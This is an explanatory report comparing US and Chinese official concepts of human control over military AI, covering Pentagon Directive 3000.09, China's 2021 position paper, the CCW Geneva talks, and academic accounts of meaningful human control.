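# US and Chinese official concepts of human control over military AI

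## Autonomous weapons, human control and the documents being compared

The governments of the United States and China both hold, as official policy, that people must stay in charge of weapons that use artificial intelligence, but they word this commitment differently. American officials write of "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Chinese diplomats write of weapons that stay under human control and that people can suspend at any time. Both countries take part in UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva, where campaigners and many other states prefer "meaningful human control". These phrases come from very different kinds of document: an internal order of the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, also called the Department of War in US government documents since 2025), Chinese diplomatic papers, and drafts from talks that have not produced a treaty.

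### What makes a weapon autonomous

States have never agreed on an international definition of autonomous weapons. The best-known definition comes from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09 ("the directive"). It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets ...". Selecting a target means identifying a particular object or group for attack, and engaging it means using force against it. The weapon doesn't have to use AI. The test is what the operator does, however simple or advanced the machine, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing by the US Congress's research staff. Israel's Harpy drone, which could find and destroy radar emitters in the early 1990s, arguably meets the definition, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons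 Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

A warship's radar 20 metres above the water can first detect a missile flying 5 metres above the waves when it is roughly 28 kilometres away, because the curve of the Earth hides it until then. At 300 metres per second, a little under the speed of sound, the missile arrives about 90 seconds later. At three times that speed, the crew has about 30 seconds to defend the ship, and an attacker may well fire several missiles together.

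Suppose a sailor must approve each shot. The ship's computer tracks incoming objects, ranks them by danger and displays them. The sailor picks one and orders fire, and the interceptor steers itself the rest of the way. Specialists call this a human "in the loop", and the Pentagon calls the weapon semi-autonomous, meaning it engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Much of the process can still be automated, including the timing of the shot and the final homing, as long as a person chooses the target.

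When many missiles are inbound, the captain may switch the system to automatic. The computer then compares each object's speed, height and heading with preset criteria and fires on any that match, while the sailor watches and can halt it. The human is now "on the loop", and the Pentagon calls this an operator-supervised autonomous weapon system. Under the directive, a supervised system still counts as an autonomous weapon because the machine selects the targets. How much the supervisor can do depends on how much time there is. Ten missiles in 90 seconds leave nine seconds for each. The directive defines these systems as ones whose operators can stop engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", which allows for some wrong shots before anyone steps in.

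If the same launcher were on an uncrewed vessel and the enemy had jammed its radio link, nobody could watch it or stop it. Someone would have chosen the area, the hours and the criteria before switching it on, but after that the human would be "out of the loop" and could exercise no further judgment.

The hardware may be identical in all these cases. Just Security gives the example of the American firm Anduril's Altius drones, which can carry out a whole attack mission by themselves. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final call on each target. The Turkish company STM says that a human operator fully performs the strikes of its Kargu-2 attack drone. But a 2021 UN report described the drone's use in Libya against convoys and retreating fighters with no data link to an operator, and some analysts concluded that it had been fully autonomous there, which STM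 disputes. So a foreign inspector who took such a weapon apart might still not learn what part a human would play in using it. This is a serious obstacle to rivals checking each other's promises about human control.

Officials add to the confusion by using the loop terms loosely. In June 2026 a Pentagon official described department policy as "ensuring a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The directive contains no such rule, and a US commitment based on it would be far less strict than the official's description implies. The Congressional Research Service points out that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons. The phrase "human judgment over the use of force" does not mean manual control of the weapon.

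### The duties that the law places on people

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law on how armed forces may fight, imposes three duties on attackers that matter most for autonomous weapons:

- **Distinction.** Attackers must tell fighters and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and may direct attacks only at military targets.
- **Proportionality.** They may not attack if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
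- **Precautions.** They must do what is feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, and must call off an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

The First Additional Protocol of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions sets out these duties more fully than any other treaty. China is a party to it. The United States signed but never ratified the protocol, yet accepts the core of all three duties as customary law, which binds states even without a treaty.

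The protocol's article on precautions places its duties on people, "those who plan or decide upon an attack". One reason is that applying the terms "excessive" and "feasible" requires someone to weigh lives against military gain in a particular situation, and no common unit exists for doing so. Another is responsibility, since a court can try a commander but not a weapon. Both governments agree that responsibility rests with people. The US Department of Defense places the duty to follow the law of war on the persons who authorize, direct or operate the weapon. In its *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs calls on all countries to treat the human as "the final subject of responsibility".

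None of this assumes that people shoot more accurately. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009 and authorizing fire on a position that snipers, a machine-gun team and radio intercepts all seemed to confirm. It was the wrong position, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos immediately told the commander who had made the decision and who was responsible for it. Ramos still wants machines to inform such decisions but never to make them in close ground combat. The US government argued in a 2018 white paper that automated target identification and engagement can hit military targets more accurately, with less risk to civilians. That may be true, but someone would still have to answer for choosing to use the weapon.

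The ship is an easy case because the open ocean holds few civilians, and an object skimming the waves towards a warship at 300 metres per second is almost certainly a missile. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work on the open ocean or at high altitude, but contrasts these settings with a city street, where a figure at a window could be hanging laundry or preparing to shoot. The case is harder when the ship is in a busy strait under an air route. A sailor who approves each shot can consider whether each object might be an airliner, and a supervisor can do so in the few seconds available. Someone who only activates the system has to judge in advance everything it might meet, and cannot call off an attack if the facts change.

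One of the main disputes is whether a person can meet the three duties in advance. Defenders of such weapons say this is possible if the user sets tight enough limits on area, time and type of target. The Pentagon takes roughly this approach in the directive, which requires a system to finish its engagements within a time and area consistent with its users' intentions, or else stop or get further input from an operator. According to the Congressional Research Service, about 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organizations want a ban, partly because they doubt that autonomous weapons can comply with distinction and proportionality.

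### The Geneva talks and the consensus rule

The main forum for that dispute is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty on weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. Its rules on particular weapons, such as landmines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, are in separate protocols, and each protocol binds only the states that accept it. The United States and China are both parties to the convention.

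CCW states began discussing what they call lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) in 2014, and in 2017 they moved the talks from informal meetings to a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). The group consists of delegations representing their governments, and it cannot make law. It works on a "rolling text", successive drafts of what a future instrument might contain. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists versions dated 18 December 2025 and 5 June 2026 among the documents for the group's 2026 sessions, which totalled ten days in March, August and September.

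The CCW decides by consensus rather than by vote, so a text passes only if no delegation objects. In *Lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a briefing paper from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, Creutz (2026) observes that this rule allows individual great powers to block decisions, and that great powers are reluctant to accept limits on these weapons while they compete over strategic technology.

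The need for consensus also encourages ambiguous wording, because delegates who need every government's assent have good reason to choose phrases that each government can interpret in its own way. When the United States and China both accept a sentence, it shows that both could tolerate the wording, but not that they understood it the same way. A draft still under discussion is even weaker evidence of agreement.

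### What force each document has

The directive binds only the Pentagon. It applies to every part of the department, from the military services to the combatant commands, and covers a weapon's design, purchase, testing and use. Some autonomous weapons need senior approval before development and again before fielding. Foreign governments have no right to hold the United States to the directive, and the executive branch can change it. The Deputy Secretary of Defense approved the current version in January 2023, and whoever holds that office can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need.

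On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. According to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, this puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. The 90 days ended on 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published an updated text, so the 2023 version remains the one to compare.

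Congress monitors these changes more than it controls them. Existing law requires the Pentagon to notify the defense committees within 30 days of any change to the directive, tell Congress about waivers, and report each year through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a rapid rewrite. Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would limit the danger if a revision shortened testing or restricted commanders' use of human judgment.

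*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defense bill on 10 June that would write both the "appropriate levels of human judgment" standard and the review process into law. The bill's passage through the full Congress was uncertain. On 22 October the Center for American Progress, a think tank, was still pressing lawmakers to include guardrails of this kind (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*). A later president could not drop a statutory standard by reissuing an internal order, so Beijing has some reason to care about the outcome.

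China's 2021 position paper is a diplomatic statement that the foreign ministry wrote for an international audience. Most of it is a list of things that "countries need to" do. Weapons "must be under human control", and countries must make efforts to ensure that humans can suspend them at any time. The paper does not mention who in the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, would approve a weapon, or what tests the weapon would have to pass. It has some political weight because other governments can cite it when dealing with Beijing, but it does not bind PLA officers.

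China does not appear to have published an internal equivalent of the directive, which sets out what American commanders must do before they field an autonomous weapon. One may exist, since the PLA keeps many of its regulations secret. A closer American match for China's paper is the State Department's Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy of November 2023, which is also diplomatic and non-binding. By November 2024, 58 states had endorsed the declaration, but China had not.

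The CCW drafts are not yet binding. To turn the rolling text into law, states would have to agree to negotiate a protocol, adopt it by consensus and then ratify it. The protocol would bind only the states that ratified it.

Governments can make the same commitment in different words. The Cove, an Australian Army site for professional writing, lists the American standard alongside Britain's "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care". These allies fight together despite the different wording, but they also train together and see much of each other's practice, which the United States and China do not. Shared terms can also differ in meaning. The White House's June memorandum defined "controllability", a word also central to Chinese policy, as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". "As needed" leaves the American user a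 discretion that China's "suspension at any time" does not obviously allow. For a shared promise to hold, both governments would have to mean the same weapons and expect the same human action at the same moment, and each would want some way to tell whether the other had kept its word.

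## What the US directive means by appropriate levels of human judgment

The American standard is one sentence near the front of the Department of Defense's directive. It requires the Pentagon to design its autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow "commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". Most of the remaining pages set out who must ensure this, and when.

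The sentence is a rule about design, so it applies first to the people who build and buy a weapon. A separate paragraph requires the people who use the weapon to take appropriate care and to follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement, which are a force's own orders on when it may fire. The sentence names commanders as well as operators, so the judgment can come from an officer who approved a mission hours earlier and never saw the target. It also refers to the use of force in general, which is broader than the behavior of a single weapon, and it does not specify when somebody has to decide.

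The requirement for appropriate levels of human judgment applies to all three of the directive's classes: semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and autonomous. The boundary of the semi-autonomous class depends partly on what counts as a "specific target group" that an operator can select. The current text defines this term, which the 2012 original did not. A particular formation of enemy tanks qualifies, but a model of tank does not. Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon group that drafted the 2012 directive, calls this the most significant clarification in the new version because it bears directly on what counts as an autonomous weapon (*DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, 2023).

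### Two rounds of senior approval

All American weapons go through testing and legal review. Some autonomous weapons also need the approval of three senior officials, twice.

The first round of approval comes before formal development, which begins at the Pentagon's Milestone B for a major program and after the preliminary design review for a smaller one. By then engineers may have spent years on research, prototypes and experiments. Michael Horowitz, who headed the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive in 2023, points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that the directive restricts none of this work. The under secretary of defense for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-ranking military officer, give the first approval. The second round comes before fielding, when the under secretary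 for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering.

In the first round, the officials work largely from plans. They must verify that the design will let commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgment "in the envisioned planning and employment processes for the weapon". They also check that the weapon will finish its attacks within the time and area its users intend, that its design and planned use take account of risks to non-targets, and that lawyers have done a preliminary review. In the second round, they require a demonstration that the weapon's controls, the doctrine for using it and the training of its crews let people exercise judgment with it, as well as a completed legal review. Much of the rest of both checklists concerns testing.

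The phrase about envisioned processes is new in the 2023 version. Scharre explains that how forces use an autonomous weapon can affect its safety and even its legality, so officials should consider the weapon together with an intended use. An approval is therefore quite specific. Suppose the Navy won approval for an autonomous anti-ship drone on the open ocean and later wanted to send it into a crowded strait. If the new setting differed substantially from the approved one, the drone would need both rounds again. New algorithms, missions, kinds of target or expected enemy countermeasures can have the same effect.

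Four kinds of weapon skip the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, ships, aircraft or vehicles against sudden or massed attack, as long as they select only objects as targets, never people;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again selecting only objects;
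- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, as in some forms of electronic attack.

Exempt weapons still have to satisfy the core sentence and pass ordinary testing and legal review. A warship's missile-defense launcher is exempt even in automatic mode, because it defends a crewed ship. A launcher on an uncrewed vessel would also be exempt if its designers gave an operator a way to intervene. If they built it to keep choosing targets after losing its radio link, it would arguably no longer be operator-supervised, and the Navy would need both approvals. The senior officials should therefore mainly see offensive weapons, unsupervised weapons and weapons that choose people as targets, and they may approve any of these.

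It is hard to know how senior reviewers would apply the standard, because there is no body of public decisions like the court cases lawyers often use to interpret vague standards. In 2023, Human Rights Watch, which co-founded the Stop Killer Robots campaign, reviewed the new directive with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. Their review cites a Pentagon spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo senior review. *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons* (Kahn 2023) found no evidence that this had changed by March 2023. When campaigners asked in January 2023 whether any weapon had gone through the process, a Pentagon official declined to discuss individual systems.

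The Deputy Secretary can also waive both rounds for urgent military need, which Scharre calls an escape clause from the entire approval process. The directive does not define urgent military need or set an expiry date for waivers. A weapon fielded under a waiver must still allow for appropriate human judgment, but the three officials would not have checked that it does.

### What changed in 2023

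Horowitz told reporters in January 2023 that the revision was "not a major policy change" and attributed its timing to bureaucratic deadlines, according to Breaking Defense (2023). The Pentagon has to reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years. Horowitz's description is fair for the core standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", which the Pentagon left unchanged. Scharre writes that changing this phrase would have been very significant, since American diplomats had made it the centerpiece of their position at the UN. Several provisions around it did change from the Department of Defense's 2012 text.

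| Provision | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Core standard | Appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force | Same |
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, area and other relevant constraints |
| What testing must achieve | "Ensure" that weapons work as intended | "Provide sufficient confidence" that they do |
| Supervised defensive weapons exempt from senior review | Those defending crewed bases, and those on board the crewed platforms they defend | Also networked weapons located elsewhere, and weapons defending uncrewed vehicles and vessels |
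| Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms that lose contact | Must not select new targets | No specific rule |
| Modified weapons | No rule on repeating the senior review | New review if the changes are substantial |
| Waiver | Three officials request it; it cannot cover legal review | Any one of four officials may request it; no exception for legal review |

The new limit on area and the rule on modified weapons make the policy stricter, but the wider exemptions loosen it. Scharre explains that under the old text people had to be near an exempt defensive weapon, where they could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. Now the Pentagon can put such a weapon on an uncrewed vessel without special approval. The exemption for defending crewed vessels also covers only local defense against sudden or massed attacks, a limit that the exemption for uncrewed vessels omits.

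The 2012 rule on lost contact required designers to ensure that an armed drone the Pentagon classed as semi-autonomous would not start choosing its own targets if it was cut off from its operator. The 2023 text partly addresses the same risk, because a drone that is meant to choose targets once its link fails has an autonomous mode and so needs senior review. But that requirement depends on what the drone's makers intend. The 2012 rule also required them to prevent the behavior, which is a stronger safeguard against a drone choosing targets by accident.

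The change to the waiver may matter less than it appears. The military services must still conduct legal reviews of these weapons under another paragraph, so a waiver probably removes only the senior officials' check that a review has taken place. The directive also changed its definition of an "unintended engagement" from force that damages people or objects the operators did not mean to target (2012) to force used against them (2023). Human Rights Watch fears that the Pentagon will now disregard harm that reaches civilians indirectly, but this objection looks overstated because both definitions include unacceptable levels of collateral damage.

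### What "appropriate" does

In its opening statement to the CCW states in April 2016, *U.S. Supports Continued Substantive Discussion of LAWS in the CCW* (Meier, 2016), the American delegation said that the relationship between human and machine extends throughout the development and use of a weapon and "is not limited to the moment of a decision to engage a target". The delegation therefore found it more useful to talk about appropriate levels of human judgment. According to Just Security's summary of a US statement from the same year, the United States called the term deliberately vague because the right level of judgment changes with the environment in which a weapon operates.

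The United States explained "appropriate" more fully in *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a working paper for the GGE. The paper calls the term flexible because no fixed level of human judgment suits every context. The right level can differ between weapons, between land, sea and air, between kinds of war, and even between functions of the same weapon. Sometimes less human involvement is better. The American examples are the Phalanx gun, the Aegis system on warships and the Patriot air-defense system, which can hit incoming missiles much faster and more accurately than a human gunner could by hand. The United States expected such cases to become more common as engineers improved autonomous functions. The amount of human involvement the standard requires can therefore fall as machines improve, even if the Pentagon leaves the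 wording unchanged.

The 2018 paper also describes an operator who controls every aspect of a weapon but reflexively presses a button to approve each strike it recommends. In the American view, this operator exercises "little, if any, judgment over the use of force". Automation can improve judgment by taking over basic tasks, which gives the operator more time to understand the wider situation. Having a human in the loop is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient to meet the American standard.

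The operators of Israel's Lavender system are a real example of the button-presser. *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), an article from the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war center at the US military academy at West Point, describes how Lavender generated tens of thousands of potential human targets early in the Gaza war that began in October 2023. Operators often spent about twenty seconds on each before authorizing a strike. By the 2018 paper's reasoning, that is barely judgment. The directive might not have covered Lavender, though, because it excludes systems that are not weapons, and Lavender is a system for recommending targets, not a weapon. CSIS argues that the Pentagon should start treating such targeting software as a weapon system.

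If nobody approves individual targets, people have to exercise judgment earlier, and the 2018 paper describes two ways to do this. A commander can confine a weapon to an area that is itself a military objective, such as an enemy headquarters complex, much as artillery crews fire at a piece of ground. Or the commander can have the weapon search for a signature that civilian objects generally lack, such as the emissions of an enemy radar. Either way, the commander's choice of area or signature settles what is a lawful target, so the weapon does not have to determine it. *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) lists, among the uses of autonomy, selecting and engaging specific targets that the commander or operator did not know about when activating the weapon.

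A judgment made in advance can go out of date. The 2018 paper gives the example of a cease-fire agreed after a commander has authorized an attack but before the weapon strikes. The attack might then count as unintended, even though the target was authorized. This is one reason for the directive's time limit on engagements.

### No human in the loop, and no banned weapon

According to Horowitz, the directive requires an informed human decision before the use of force, so that someone is accountable and the attack complies with the law. The directive does not contain the words "human in the loop", and Horowitz writes that the omission was intentional.

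With the Phalanx, a commander authorizes the ship's defense and an operator decides when to switch the gun to automatic. The next case is a future air-to-air missile that uses AI to find its target where the enemy has cut communications. A commander authorizes the use of force and an operator launches the missile, but nobody can overrule it after that. Horowitz compares it to existing radar-guided missiles and says the difference is a smarter seeker. An uncrewed aircraft ordered to hunt enemy bombers in an active war zone would find and fire at them by itself, and the human judgment would lie with the commander who authorized the mission. An autonomous tank is the hardest case because it could meet such varied situations and targets on the ground. Horowitz expects it would need a lot of human oversight and a narrower mission unless AI advanced substantially.

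So the standard tightens when the battlefield is messy. But the human decision moves further from the individual target at each step from the gun to the aircraft, and Horowitz considers all of these arrangements compatible with human judgment. US policy does promise a human in the loop for one kind of weapon. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review commits the US to keeping a human in the loop for decisions about nuclear use.

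It is less clear whether somebody must be able to stop a weapon after launch. According to the Lieber Institute article, the standard requires commanders and operators to be able to intervene and override when necessary. That goes further than the directive, which includes the power to terminate an engagement only in its definition of operator-supervised weapons. All weapons covered by the directive need clear procedures for switching functions on and off, and the Pentagon's AI principles, which the directive incorporates, call for the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". A missile that nobody can overrule would seem to fail this principle, unless the principle is about withdrawing a faulty type from service. A foreign government therefore cannot safely infer from the phrase "human judgment" that somebody will be able to stop the weapon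 after launch.

The directive also does not ban any type of weapon. Meier told the CCW states in 2016 that it "neither encourages nor prohibits" the development of lethal autonomous weapons, and Kahn and Horowitz both describe the 2023 version similarly. Kahn recalls that Human Rights Watch mischaracterized the 2012 text as the world's first moratorium on such weapons. Horowitz writes that many people inside the Pentagon believed autonomous weapons were prohibited, and he and Kahn both think this misunderstanding slowed the department's work on them.

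The rule on time and area comes closest to a prohibition. Scharre takes it to mean that the Pentagon cannot field an autonomous weapon that is unbounded in both time and area. The waiver does not cover this rule, because the rule is in the same paragraph as the core sentence. But the bounds are whatever the commander and operator intend. A commander who intended a weapon to hunt submarines across a whole sea for a month would apparently satisfy the rule if the weapon reliably stopped when the month ended.

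### An undefined standard

Human Rights Watch objects to the core sentence mainly because neither version of the directive makes clear what an appropriate level of human judgment is or who will determine it.

For weapons that need senior review, the directive names the three officials who must verify at each stage that the weapon allows appropriate levels of human judgment. The military services must design exempt weapons to allow that judgment and certify that operators are trained to exercise it. The 2023 revision also created a working group to advise on which weapons need review, and it required program managers to record why they conclude that a weapon is exempt. Scharre considers these changes important because the old directive left officials unsure how to start a review or whom to ask.

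Human Rights Watch is correct on the first point, that no definition exists. Horowitz's account of an informed human decision before the use of force is a partial reply. It rules out fielding a weapon that starts attacking without any person having authorized force, or one whose users have no idea what it will do. Scharre's think tank, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), went a little further in a statement to the CCW states. According to CNAS (2016), people need enough information about the weapon, the targets and the context, and enough time, to make an informed decision that an attack is lawful, but they do not have to supervise the weapon in real time.

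Neither account is in the directive, and neither specifies how much information or time is enough. The United States defends the lack of a fixed threshold by arguing that any threshold would be wrong for some weapon, and the contrast between a Phalanx gun and an autonomous tank makes this persuasive. But the directive could have set different minimums for different settings, or required the Pentagon to publish its reasons for finding a level appropriate. The officials who apply the standard also decide what it means, and an outsider has almost no way to show that they got it wrong. This would be a serious weakness in a promise to a rival, though it may be tolerable in an internal order, where superiors can ask questions and see classified files.

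### The dispute with Anthropic

In February 2026 the standard came up in a contract dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude. According to the Lieber Institute article, the Pentagon insisted on access for "any lawful use" and resisted additional contractual restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Pentagon's resulting agreement with OpenAI, a competitor, referred instead to existing policy requirements for human control.

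The Pentagon was defending the flexibility that the directive gives it. A contractual ban on fully autonomous weapons would have been a fixed rule, whereas the directive only requires approval for them. The phrase "any lawful use" is even more permissive, because the United States does not think that the law of war forbids these weapons. A reference to existing policy gives a supplier some assurance, but only as much as the policy provides, and the Pentagon can rewrite it. The department fought over this even though, according to Just Security, nobody has reported that it deploys offensive weapons of this kind.

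### The update that President Trump ordered

Four months later, the White House's memorandum NSPM-11 addressed both the contracts and the directive. It tells national security agencies to ensure that no company can disable or block an AI system on which American forces depend, and to end contracts with firms that show a repeated pattern of conduct inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a law firm's client alert, interprets this as aimed at AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The memorandum also orders an update to the directive, which the alert warns could signal a major change in policy on autonomous warfare.

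Under the brief instructions for the update, the Pentagon must account for the rapid development of AI, and the new text should ensure the adoption of AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The text must also fit the memorandum's general policies, which include rigorous testing and removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. The memorandum does not contain the phrase "human judgment". A weapon can respect the chain of command by doing what a commander ordered, even if the commander understood little about what it would attack. The Pentagon could therefore follow the president's instructions whether it keeps, weakens or drops the core sentence.

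The Pentagon had not published a revised directive by early December 2026. It may be late, or it may have issued a text without releasing it, although it published both earlier versions. The memorandum also ordered a classified annex on sensitive national security issues within the same 90 days, so some of the new policy may never be public. Meanwhile, the department is reorganizing for autonomous warfare. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on 2 December that officials had set deadlines for a new command that Hegseth had proposed two months before the memo.

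The yearly reviews may matter more than the first update. The 2012 directive hardly changed for a decade, and in that time American diplomats built a negotiating position on one phrase from it, "appropriate levels of human judgment." At each review, the Pentagon could keep the phrase but slightly widen the exemptions, so that over time fewer weapons would need senior officials' approval. American diplomats could still quote the same phrase in Geneva.

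## What meaningful human control requires and why the United States objects to it

In March 2013 a British defense minister told Parliament that weapons would always operate under human control. But in guidance from 2011, the same ministry had said it would be only "a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors, and that this would be legal if the control system properly assessed the law's requirements. *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by Article 36, a British group that works for legal limits on weapons, pointed out the contradiction and introduced the phrase "meaningful human control".

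Article 36 reasoned that somebody always sets some parameters for a weapon's mission. If setting parameters is enough, a promise of human control excludes almost nothing. The group therefore asked governments to guarantee meaningful human control over each individual attack, with at least three requirements:

- **Information.** The operator and the planners know enough about the target area, the reason for suggesting a particular object as a target, the aims of the mission and the weapon's likely effects.
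- **Action.** A human operator starts the attack by a positive act.
- **Accountability.** The people who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for the result.

One attack may include several target objects. But Article 36 holds that human control is no longer meaningful once a weapon carries out several attacks that each need a separate, timely assessment of the target and its surroundings.

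The phrase "meaningful human control" became a major theme of the first CCW meeting on autonomous weapons in May 2014. According to the Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Law and Meaningful Human Control*, Austria, Croatia, Germany, Norway and Switzerland firmly backed a rule that humans must control each individual attack. In April 2018, Human Rights Watch (2018) told delegates that virtually all states wanted to keep human control over the use of force. Most said "control", and a few said "intervention" or "judgment". Some added "meaningful", "effective" or "appropriate" to stress that the control should be real.

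The phrase "meaningful human control" spread partly because it was so open to interpretation. Article 36 (2016), the group that coined it, explained that it had always offered the phrase as a way to structure the debate. The group had listed "appropriate" and "human judgement" among the terms for the same or a similar idea, so it did not see the American wording as a rival concept. According to *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons*, the drawback of this openness is that nobody knows what the concept means in practice.

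### What control would require in one attack

Suppose a commander believes four enemy rocket launchers are hidden along a ten-kilometer valley. The commander sends a drone to search the valley for three hours and destroy any launcher its software identifies. Nobody approves the individual strikes. After two hours, families fleeing a nearby town start driving trucks through the valley, and the crew of one launcher parks it beside a school.

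Under Article 36's test, the launch is a positive act and the commander can answer for it. But attacking the launcher beside the school needs a separate decision, because somebody has to weigh the danger to the school against the value of destroying that launcher. One decision could have covered all four launchers if they had stood together on an empty firing position.

*Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes 2016), a briefing for CCW delegates, divides control into four elements. The technology must be predictable, reliable and transparent. The user must have accurate information about the outcome sought, the technology and the setting. A person must act while that information is still relevant, with some potential for timely intervention afterwards. Somebody must be accountable. Moyes was the managing partner of Article 36, and the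 briefing is stricter than the 2013 paper about who must decide. It requires a decision by a tactical commander, who is close enough to the attack to apply the law to it, and does not accept a general's approval of the wider campaign as a substitute.

In the valley, the commander's information goes out of date when the trucks arrive, so the potential for intervention becomes important. Roff and Moyes allow the intervention to come from another system or process. A drone that automatically stopped attacking when its sensors detected civilian traffic might meet their standard, even without a radio link. They also hold that a weapon may not move from one attack to the next without a human order. But they concede that the law sets no practical limits on how far apart the targets of one attack may be or how long it may last. Two military lawyers could therefore disagree about whether the operation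 in the valley is one attack or four.

In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, Horowitz and Scharre (2015) examined weapons that armed forces already use without controversy and drew three components of meaningful human control from what their users have in common: operators make informed, conscious decisions; they have enough information to ensure that their action is lawful; and design, testing and training give them effective control over the weapon's use. To show what this excludes, they describe a person in a room who presses a button whenever a light bulb comes on. If each press fires a weapon, a human has fired it, but without knowing anything about the target or the consequences.

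Horowitz and Scharre reject a stricter proposal from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts critical of autonomous weapons. In 2014 that committee demanded full awareness of the target area and a way to suspend the attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre reply that commanders have lacked perfect awareness since at least the invention of the catapult, and that nobody can call back a thrown rock. In their view, a missile that nobody can recall is still under effective control if trained operators understand how it behaves and where it fails. The drone could meet that standard even if nobody could stop it, provided the commander had good grounds to expect no civilians for three hours and knew how the software would treat a truck. The following year their think tank, CNAS, added that people must remain able to determine when a weapon is no longer appropriate and attacks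 should stop. It also wanted limits on autonomy so that a failure could not become a catastrophe.

These components are close to American policy, which is unsurprising because Scharre led the drafting of the 2012 directive and Horowitz later ran the office that revised it. They cite the directive's rules on testing, time limits and training as ways to keep a weapon controllable. They leave open whether meaningful human control restates existing law or adds to it. If it adds to the law, a weapon that met the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions could still be illegal because humans lacked meaningful control over it.

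The most abstract account is *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, two philosophers at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands. They adapted a theory of when people are morally responsible for their own actions and set two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, which they call tracking and tracing.

Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons for acting, and to the facts that bear on those reasons, across a wide range of circumstances, including ones that did not occur in testing. Their example is an image classifier that did well at telling wolves from huskies because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf. The drone could have a similar fault. If most launchers in its training images were under camouflage nets, it might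 find all four launchers in the valley and also destroy a farm truck under a net. The commander's reason for attacking is that a vehicle fires rockets, but the software would be responding to netting, so four correct hits would not show that the drone was under control.

Tracing means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. If the engineers know about the nets but assume that the commander will deal with the problem, and the commander accepts responsibility but does not know about the problem, then no one person meets both conditions. The drone is outside meaningful human control, even though nobody has acted in bad faith.

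Neither condition requires a person to approve each strike, whereas some other scholars insist on a human decision close to the moment of every attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven nevertheless doubt that present systems could meet the tracking condition on a disorderly battlefield. They also accept the uncomfortable result that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack may have full control of it. That control makes the commander responsible for the attack, which remains a crime.

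### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defense system that engages both aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorize each shot, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. Its manufacturer, Raytheon, described this as automated operation with a human override, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

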